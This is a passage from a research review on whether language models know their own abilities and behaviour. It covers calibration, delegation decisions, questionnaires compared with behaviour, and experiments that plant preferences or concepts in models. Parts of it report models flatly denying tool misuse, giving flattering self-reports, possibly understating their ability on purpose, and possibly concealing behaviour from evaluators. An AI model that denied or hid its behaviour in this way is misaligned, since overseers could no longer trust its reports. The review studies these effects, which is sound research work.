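In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models for a choice rather than a probability. Models from six families decided whether to solve each of 490 mathematics problems or delegate it to a stronger system. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to a difficult competition. In a separate run, the models attempted every problem. Each model had chosen to solve more problems than it got right in that run, and some had chosen to solve nearly all 490.

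This is consistent with Barkan and colleagues' finding, but it is weaker evidence of overconfidence. A model that correctly estimated its chances at 60% on every problem might sensibly attempt them all and get 60% right, without having overestimated its ability. Whether it should have delegated depends on the downsides of a wrong answer and of asking for help.

The result also depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of this is

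1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

which is 83% when *p* is 0.3. A decision to try such a problem will usually look overconfident after one attempt and justified after five.

A model can also attempt about as many problems as it can solve but misjudge which ones those are. After one kind of training, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions about which to attempt were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

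### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model about its effort or ability may predict its mistakes better than asking about its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave 12 models 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding, ability and self-esteem, and the task's pleasantness and relevance to its goals, from 1 to 10, and then its confidence. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks.

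On the harder tasks, the best rating raised the AUROC by an average of 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers compared confidence with whichever rating turned out best.

Effort and confidence are different subjects, so a difference between the two ratings is not strictly a format effect. A model can also base its effort rating on the length of the solution it has just written. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so effort ratings could predict mistakes without any deeper self-knowledge. The ratings stayed much the same when the researchers changed the format itself, by using words instead of numbers or asking for one rating at a time.

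### Judging a whole subject

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects, once without any history and again after reading a session of 50 questions with comments from simulated users. These users sometimes approved wrong answers, criticised right ones or gave no verdict.

Without any history, 11 of the 18 models underestimated themselves on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, but its average estimate was about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Reports this low could reflect poor self-knowledge, a misreading of the question, or deliberate understatement.

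This seems to contradict Barkan and colleagues, whose models all overestimated themselves on single tasks. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and a model that gets 93% right can overestimate its accuracy by at most seven percentage points. The two models in LADDER that overestimated themselves most, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, got 61% and 42% right. Nobody has asked the same models about the same questions both one at a time and as whole subjects, so the effect of the way of asking alone is unknown.

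Fifteen of the 18 models made less accurate estimates after reading the session than without it. GLM-5's average error rose from about 10 percentage points to 43. All the models correctly repeated their true accuracy when the prompt supplied it, so they had no trouble stating the numbers.

Unreliable feedback explains part of the problem. When Yin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 correct marks for 398 answers, its estimates of its own accuracy were off by about 1 percentage point on average. When they reversed 30% of the marks, the average error rose to 29 points. A model that was right 93% of the time and relied entirely on the marks would be off by about 26 points, so GPT-5.5 may have treated them all as correct.

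Some of the errors in the main experiment come from the scoring. A subject could count with only two scored answers, in which case the measured accuracy for that session could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model's long-run accuracy was 75%, a perfect estimate of it would still miss the two-question result by 28 points on average. This matters less for the average over- or underestimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

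Estimates can also score well in LADDER without identifying a model's strongest subjects. For 14 of the 18 models, using the same figure for every subject, based on the average feedback, was more accurate than any statistical method that estimated each subject separately. Yin and colleagues therefore report the error in the overall level separately from the error in the differences between subjects.

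### Changing only the format

These studies changed several things at once:

| Study | What the model gives | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | A probability, or a decision to accept a job | Before or during the task | One task |
| Yang and colleagues | A decision to solve or delegate | Before | One problem |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Seven ratings from 1 to 10 | Mainly after | One task |
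| Yin and colleagues | An estimated accuracy | Before or after a session | A whole subject |

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for their confidence before and after they answered the same questions. The later estimates were usually better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The gains were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem may reveal how hard it is. But Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

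The scale on which models report their confidence matters too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that models use only a few points on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. All seven models they tested on different scales distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about correctness, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

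Part of the difference between scales may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang divided the answers into high and low confidence at fixed points, one of which was 90% of the way up the scale. Only a 5 is above that point on a scale from 0 to 5, but both 19 and 20 are above it on a scale from 0 to 20. Some of their other measures don't need a cut-off, and comparing scales on one of these, the AUROC, would avoid the problem.

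Asking a model to compare its confidence in two answers can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than asking it to rate each answer. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) showed five models pairs of questions with the models' own answers and asked which answer they were more confident about. They turned these choices into a ranking, using Elo ratings and similar methods, and measured how accurate each model would be if it could skip the questions it was least sure of. On average, this score was 3.5% higher with comparisons than with direct ratings. Part of the gain probably came from asking more often, since it shrank to 1.7% when the researchers combined 15 repeated answers and ratings for each question. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The method only ranks answers by confidence, so it can't by itself show whether a model is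 overconfident.

A change in the measuring procedure can reverse a conclusion. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probability that the models assigned to the words of their answers. They kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer when they measured its probability. When that text was just the question, the word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the word probabilities' average rose to 0.757. Which measure performed better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A study that used only one of these contexts could therefore reach the wrong general conclusion about whether models state their confidence accurately.

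Researchers may also treat two formats as tests of different abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same two sets of difficult questions to ask models for a confidence percentage and to ask them, yes or no, whether they know the answer. It counts the percentage as a test of metacognition and the yes-or-no answer as a test of self-awareness, and scores them differently. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from the format or the scoring, even if the model used the same judgement for both.

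### Knowledge of itself or of difficulty

A model can rank tasks well by how likely it is to succeed just by recognising which ones are hard for language models in general. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a predictor that used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer. It had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. Above-chance discrimination therefore isn't enough to show that a model has information specific to itself.

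*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models' reports about what they can do reflect their own abilities. Twenty models gave yes-or-no answers about whether they could solve problems from six collections. If each model was describing its own ability, then when one said yes and another said no, the one that said yes should have done better. Across the collections, the link between the models' answers and their relative performance was barely stronger than chance, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for overall differences in performance. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's results about as well as its own.

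When asked whether they could solve mathematics problems, the reasoning models tried to solve them. That may be a sensible way to answer, but it means the apparent exception for mathematics doesn't show that the models knew their abilities in advance.

The yes-or-no format may have hidden some self-knowledge, since a model that puts its chances at 60% and one that puts them at 90% may both answer yes. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used decisions to delegate instead of self-reports and reached a more positive conclusion. For most of the models it tested, an earlier measure of uncertainty predicted when they delegated, even after controlling for superficial features of the questions. The two studies differed in their controls as well as their formats, so comparing them doesn't show which format is more accurate.

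### Skill categories and test scores

Performance can also help check skill categories, such as those in models' lists of their own abilities. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities on which models differ, models that do well on one reasoning test should tend to do well on others, but not necessarily on knowledge tests. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for such groups of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the tasks as questionnaire items and the models as respondents.

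In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tests. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started from categories used for human abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their final statistical model instead had one factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

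More recent analyses mostly find a general factor too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one in scores from a public leaderboard, with some extra overlap between two knowledge-heavy tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five tests.

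These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests researchers include. Suppose five tests each measure a general ability plus a skill of their own, and each separate skill has a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, the general ability might have a variance of 9, so any two tests would correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models of similar ability, its variance might be only 1, and the correlation would be 0.5. When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the main component explains this share of the variance:

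[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*

That is 92% for the mixed sample and 60% for the similar models, even though the tests are the same. Adding tests of an unrelated skill would lower both figures.

Narrower skill categories can still be right when there is a general factor. Factor analysis uses differences between models, so, like Hung's coefficient, it leaves out whatever they have in common. If every model were better at summarising than at counting letters, that difference would not appear as a factor, but a model that listed summarising as a strength would be right.

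Moran and Whiting compared the structure of models' performance with that of their confidence. One main dimension explained much of the variation in each, but the two dimensions matched mostly on problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. On problems where models differed, the two dimensions were largely unrelated.

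## What models say they value or would do, checked against their behaviour

Researchers can use an answer key to check a model's prediction that it will answer a question correctly, but they have no key for a statement such as "I wouldn't lie under pressure". To check that, they have to put the model under pressure many times, count how often it lies and compare the result with what it said. A close match may still not show that the model knows its own behaviour, because it may be describing AI assistants in general and happen to be a typical one.

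### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed *Strangers to Themselves* around that problem. They tested twelve configurations, made up of six small or mid-sized models and three others (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each run with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured factual knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a mistaken user, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

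Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour under several conditions. In the test of giving in, each condition is an exam subject. After the model answers a question correctly, a user insists on another option, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. A prediction method predicts the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A method that predicts the same rate everywhere scores 0, since it can't show where the behaviour is more common.

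Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods, including these:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's stated rate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would make it more likely to act | 0.22 |
| The model's prediction for itself after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
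| The same question, with the items, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions for themselves, with the items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behaviour better when they chose between two situations than when they stated a rate, probably because a model can say where it is more likely to misbehave without admitting that it often does. In the test of tool misuse, every model flatly denied misusing tools when asked directly, but the models' choices still gave some information about where misuse was more likely. Most of the study's controls test whether that information was about the model itself.

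### What each control catches

A low correlation might only mean that the measured rates are noisy. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. It is the square root of the reliability of the measured rates, so a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. They kept only combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability of at least 0.5. In these, the correlation for predictions made with the exact items was typically only 27% of the ceiling.

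The behaviour of other models catches a different error, which is giving a model credit for knowing what is true of all models. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is about

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure of self-prediction therefore means little for factual knowledge and much more for rule-breaking, where direct questions scored 0.01.

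With the exact items, the control question about AI agents in general did about as well as the question about the model itself (difference −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.03). The two versions also scored within 0.01 of each other when the researchers described the situation in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. This second comparison addresses the possibility that the generic question had an unfair advantage because its wording also made a graded answer seem more natural.

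Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging the other models' answers, which removes individual quirks. A fairer comparison scores one model's predictions against each model's behaviour in turn. Those predictions correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

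Showing a model its own past rates raised its score to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when given the same records. To check whether Claude was just better at using the records, the researchers gave six models one another's records. The models predicted no better from their own records (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

A model might also know what it would do and refuse to admit it. Survey researchers handle embarrassing questions with a list experiment, in which respondents report how many behaviours on a list apply to them, but not which ones. If adding the sensitive behaviour to the list raises the average count from 2.1 to 2.4, the respondent would do it about 30% of the time, although no single answer reveals this. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, and the correlation between the resulting estimates and behaviour was 0.00 (interval −0.09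 to 0.10). A model that recognised the technique could still keep its count down, so the result is stronger evidence against simple embarrassment than against deliberate concealment.

Other attempts to get past the denials worked only for particular models. When a question about tool misuse used slang and said that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with its behaviour. The same wording produced flat denials or noise from the other models. A study that tested only Maverick might have reported that informal language brings out self-knowledge.

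Unstable answers don't explain these failures, because when the researchers split the repeated answers in half, the halves agreed at 0.8 to 0.95. A direct answer can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still contain almost no information about the model that gives it. A researcher who checked only repeatability would conclude that the model has a definite view of its own behaviour. That may be true, but the view is mostly of AI assistants in general.

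Models' predictions may still reflect a little self-knowledge. Predictions made with the exact items added some information beyond other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly for demographic bias and giving in to users. On the two airline evaluations, asking about the model itself worked better than asking the generic question (0.11 versus −0.09, and 0.22 versus 0.02). But each evaluation had only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well.

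The larger models' direct answers were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the interval for the difference (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out an improvement. The agentic tests are less conclusive than the others because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and had to guess how the rest would go.

### The flattering shift

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably when asked about "you" than they rated AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the general rate. Seeing the exact items reduced the gap to 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned.

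The shift resembles socially desirable responding, but the models may also have understood the two questions differently. They may have answered "Would you?" with a policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a rate of exactly 0, but estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In 27% of item-by-item pairs, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher figure for AI agents, while only 3% had the reverse.

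Describing the test more fully could make a model deny the behaviour more strongly. When the prompt gave only a short description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction that it would choose wrong answers that earn more points was 75%. The average fell to 0% when the prompt explained how the test worked and named the behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as a less biased substitute. Its estimates are less biased on average because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but individual estimates were no more accurate. Without the items, they were off by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 25 for the question about the model itself. They were 31 percentage points too high for choosing wrong answers to gain points and 35 too low for tool misuse.

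### Training a model on its own record

Models can learn to predict themselves better, but the training also changes the behaviour they are predicting. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much more often the models endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four became better at predicting this gap, but training also changed the gap, by an average of 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B. The correlation between Llama's predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93 when measured against the trained model's behaviour, and to 0.74 when measured against the original model's.

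Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate without improving its self-knowledge, because it can make the model behave more like other models. After training, Llama's direct reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22, but predictions of its behaviour based on other models improved by 0.13 with no input from Llama. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

The gains were also mostly limited to material similar to the training data. Another kind of training taught models to predict details of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its direct reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that the computation for a reply already contains information about that reply, while no single computation contains information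 about how often the model does something across many situations. They did not test this by examining the models' internals.

### A questionnaire about what assistants do

Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model, so a model could score higher by predicting how AI assistants behave in general. Such predictions would not help in a comparison between models, because they cannot show which of 25 assistants is the most cautious. Contreras made that comparison in June 2026, using his questionnaire for language models.

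Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests. When the scores didn't match behaviour, it could mean that models' self-reports were uninformative or that human traits such as extraversion were the wrong terms for describing how models differ. Contreras therefore based his 300 items on behaviour that researchers had already seen vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing too readily, and kept the five-point scale of a standard human questionnaire. Factor analysis of the models' ratings produced five traits, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

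Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 responses for measuring behaviour. Three AI models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The self-report items described what assistants do, so borrowed human vocabulary can't be the main cause of the gap between self-reports and behaviour.

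Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the mismatch with self-reports either. Human raters agreed with each other most about guardedness, and the AI judges' ratings correlated 0.63 with theirs, yet models' self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

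Self-report and behaviour seemed to agree only on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40. Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect self-report to about 0.55. But the interval around 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so chance could have produced the result. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and more strongly with unrequested offers of further help (0.35). This fits the items on verbosity, which concerned disclaimers, preambles and offers.

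Question format may still explain part of the gap. Contreras compared ratings on a scale with open conversation, and the models ranked differently on his scenario questions than on his rating questions. His result rules out one explanation for why questionnaires fail, but it doesn't show that every kind of self-report would fail.

### Human questionnaires and realistic requests

Two studies from 2025 compared models' answers to human questionnaires with the kind of text users request. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires on Schwartz's values and two on personality. They then took 104 real requests for advice or discussion, each with five prepared responses, and calculated how likely each model was to give each response. An earlier study of 681 people had linked the responses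 to particular values and traits, so these probabilities provided a second profile of each model.

The two value questionnaires produced similar rankings (an average correlation of 0.74), as did the two personality questionnaires (0.77). But the value questionnaires correlated only about 0.3 with the profile from response probabilities, and the personality questionnaires only 0.26 and 0.11. The personality correlations are especially rough because each ranking has just five traits, and they ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 across models. Longer responses are less probable because they contain more words, but the gap remained when the researchers corrected for length.

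Human participants' questionnaire scores did predict which responses they considered similar to their own thinking. This makes the weak result for models more informative, although the human test compared two kinds of self-report and did not examine what people would write.

Questionnaire items often make their purpose obvious, and this seems to help models answer consistently. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide which value or trait they measured, the models became less consistent across items on the same subject. Some of the consistency that earlier researchers took for a stable character may therefore come from models recognising the test.

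Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, chose subjects where a misleading score could do more harm. They gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and matched each with a practical task:

| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in gender-stereotyped words |
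| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Whether white users got better-off areas |
| Morality | Advise on realistic dilemmas | Which moral values the advice supported |

The questionnaires passed several standard checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the items were reworded, and models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency more, with Qwen 2.5 7B keeping only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

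None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. The correlations for morality were weakly positive or negative. Those for sexism and racism were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against applicants for senior jobs.

The agreement between the sexism and racism scores illustrates Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods. Both scores came from ratings of openly offensive statements, which safety training teaches models to reject. A request for a reference letter contains no such statement. However, sexism and racism were each tested with only one task, and a model can reject hostile claims about women while using stereotyped praise. The negative correlations show that these questionnaires cannot safely replace tests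 of letters and housing advice, but different tasks might have produced a different result.

### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some preferences carry over well. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models, which they did not name, for their preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. The models compared them in pairs and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then used separate conversations to test whether the preferences influenced other behaviour:

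| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with stated preference |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one slightly less, two unaffected |
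| Longer tasks with tools | No detectable effect |

The first result comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Dividing a sum of money is a more independent test, and so are the refusals, since nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But an entity's reputation could explain both a low ranking and a high refusal rate, if training has taught models to avoid controversial organisations.

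The effect on accuracy was tiny. The most affected model answered 89.5% of questions correctly for its favourite entities and 88.9% for its least favourite. The longer tasks used only ten entities and five attempts per task, so an effect that small could have gone undetected. Still, the results fit Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did no better work for a cause they ranked highly.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, also reported that values predict behaviour, but they inferred those values from models' choices in dilemmas. The models' stated values did not match these choices. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models placed privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly but first in their choices. These figures come from forced choices, and Mahajan and colleagues later showed how much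 such a gap depends on whether models can give a neutral answer.

The values inferred from models' choices in the dilemmas correlated with their scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that gave more weight to privacy scored better (a correlation of 0.51), while those that gave more weight to care scored worse (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about one. The six correlations are not independent, because a value can rise in the ranking only if others fall. Safety training could also make models both protect privacy and refuse harmful requests, without either tendency causing the other.

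### Why some preferences carry over

These studies differ in how closely the question matches the behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that people's attitudes predict their actions best when both concern the same specific thing. Slama and colleagues asked models about particular entities and then observed their advice about the same entities. Asking whether privacy matters more than care, and then presenting a dilemma about a child's essay, is a looser match because the question doesn't specify how either value applies to the dilemma. Blandfort and Pawar's direct questions were more specific, but they asked for a rate across many cases, which a model has to estimate.

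The effect of a model's preferences also depends on the kind of behaviour. In Slama and colleagues' study, preferences strongly affected which entity a model recommended but barely affected how well the model worked. Training rewards correct answers regardless of who benefits, but advice about donations has no correct answer to override a preference.

Even a model's choices in one setting may not match its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict decisions in the final round of economic games, when players have no future moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money a model won for itself. Errors about the partner's winnings and about environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

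The positive results on donations also lack the control that removed most of the apparent self-knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*. Slama and colleagues calculated their correlations across entities within each model, so a view that all assistants share about which causes deserve money would count toward them as much as a view specific to one model. Asking each model what AI assistants in general would recommend, or predicting its advice from another model's preferences, would show how much of the correlation is specific to that model. A shared preference is just as useful to a user who wants to know which way the advice will lean, but it would be a mistake to present it as distinctive of one model.

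## Tests in which the true answer was planted in the model

When a model's self-report doesn't match its behaviour, either the question or the behavioural test could be at fault. Researchers can test the question by planting a known answer. They train a disposition into a model, or insert a pattern into its hidden states, and check which questions elicit an accurate report of it. A format that fails to elicit a report of a planted trait is insensitive, and one that elicits reports of a trait nobody planted is biased. The question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act could reveal only bias.

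Researchers need to measure both the hit rate (the share of planted cases in which the model reports the trait) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unplanted cases in which it reports the trait). The hit rate alone is not enough because a model that always answers "yes" has a perfect one, even though its answers contain no information about whether the trait was planted.

### Preferences trained in through choices

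In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse by training them further on a narrow set of examples that showed the behaviour without describing it. The models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out two possible explanations in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The models may have had access to their new tendency, or training them to take risks may also have trained them to call themselves risk-takers.

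Plunkett and colleagues planted something more detailed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, and always chose the option with the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × attribute value)

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −20 for floor area, and attribute values run from 0 to 1. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 72 − 6 = 66, and one with 0.4 and 0.9 scores 32 − 18 = 14, so he chooses the first flat. The models received 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

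The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights as numbers.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights estimated from choices and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with weights stated by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
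| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so a model couldn't work them out from what people usually want in a flat, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The stated numbers contained information about the planted preferences, but less than the choices did. But the choices had an advantage because the training examples were also choices.

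*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) showed that asking a model to state its preferences as numbers can miss planted preferences that already guide most of its choices. The study repeated the training on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested the 32-billion-parameter version as it learned. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated 0.82 with the planted weights, but its stated weights correlated only about 0.25 with those it used in its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included self-reports. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the ones the models used.

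Before any of this training, every Qwen3 model except the smallest already stated weights that agreed with its choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense about products shaped both the stated weights and the choices. Planting random weights removes this source of agreement.

They also looked for the cause of the delay inside the model. By removing the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter version supports this. The model reported its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

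Finally, they estimated how much each part of the changes made by training contributed to choices and to self-reports, in 32 pairs of models. On a measure where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This is some of the most direct evidence that two formats can draw on the same internal information in one model and on different information in another. But the accurate models were all built on the later version of Qwen3 and the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the gap in similarity may partly reflect some other difference between the versions.

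### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour and test whether its predictions about itself change to match. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would be an even number. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicted itself only from patterns in those facts, the second should have predicted it about as well.

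Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap.

The researchers then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. It had not been trained on any predictions about its new answers.

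Binder and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the model may simply work out its answer internally and then read off the second letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would use information an outsider lacks, but argue that it wouldn't show that the model monitors its own states. It would also explain why the models failed to predict the length of their response or the main character of a story they would write, which they could hardly work out in one step. The models also had no special advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

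Success also depended on the training. Before it, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The results therefore give little support to ordinary questionnaires, which ask models without such training about their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can also change the behaviour being predicted.

### Inserting a concept

Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, but a researcher can also plant a state for the length of one answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) did this with Claude models. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern, which represents bread, to the hidden states while the model answered an unrelated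 question.

The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and identified the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes about its own error-free run of 100 pairs.

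Inserting a concept did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its correct detections. Lindsey also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought just so it could mention the concept. To test this, he told the model it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of insertions.

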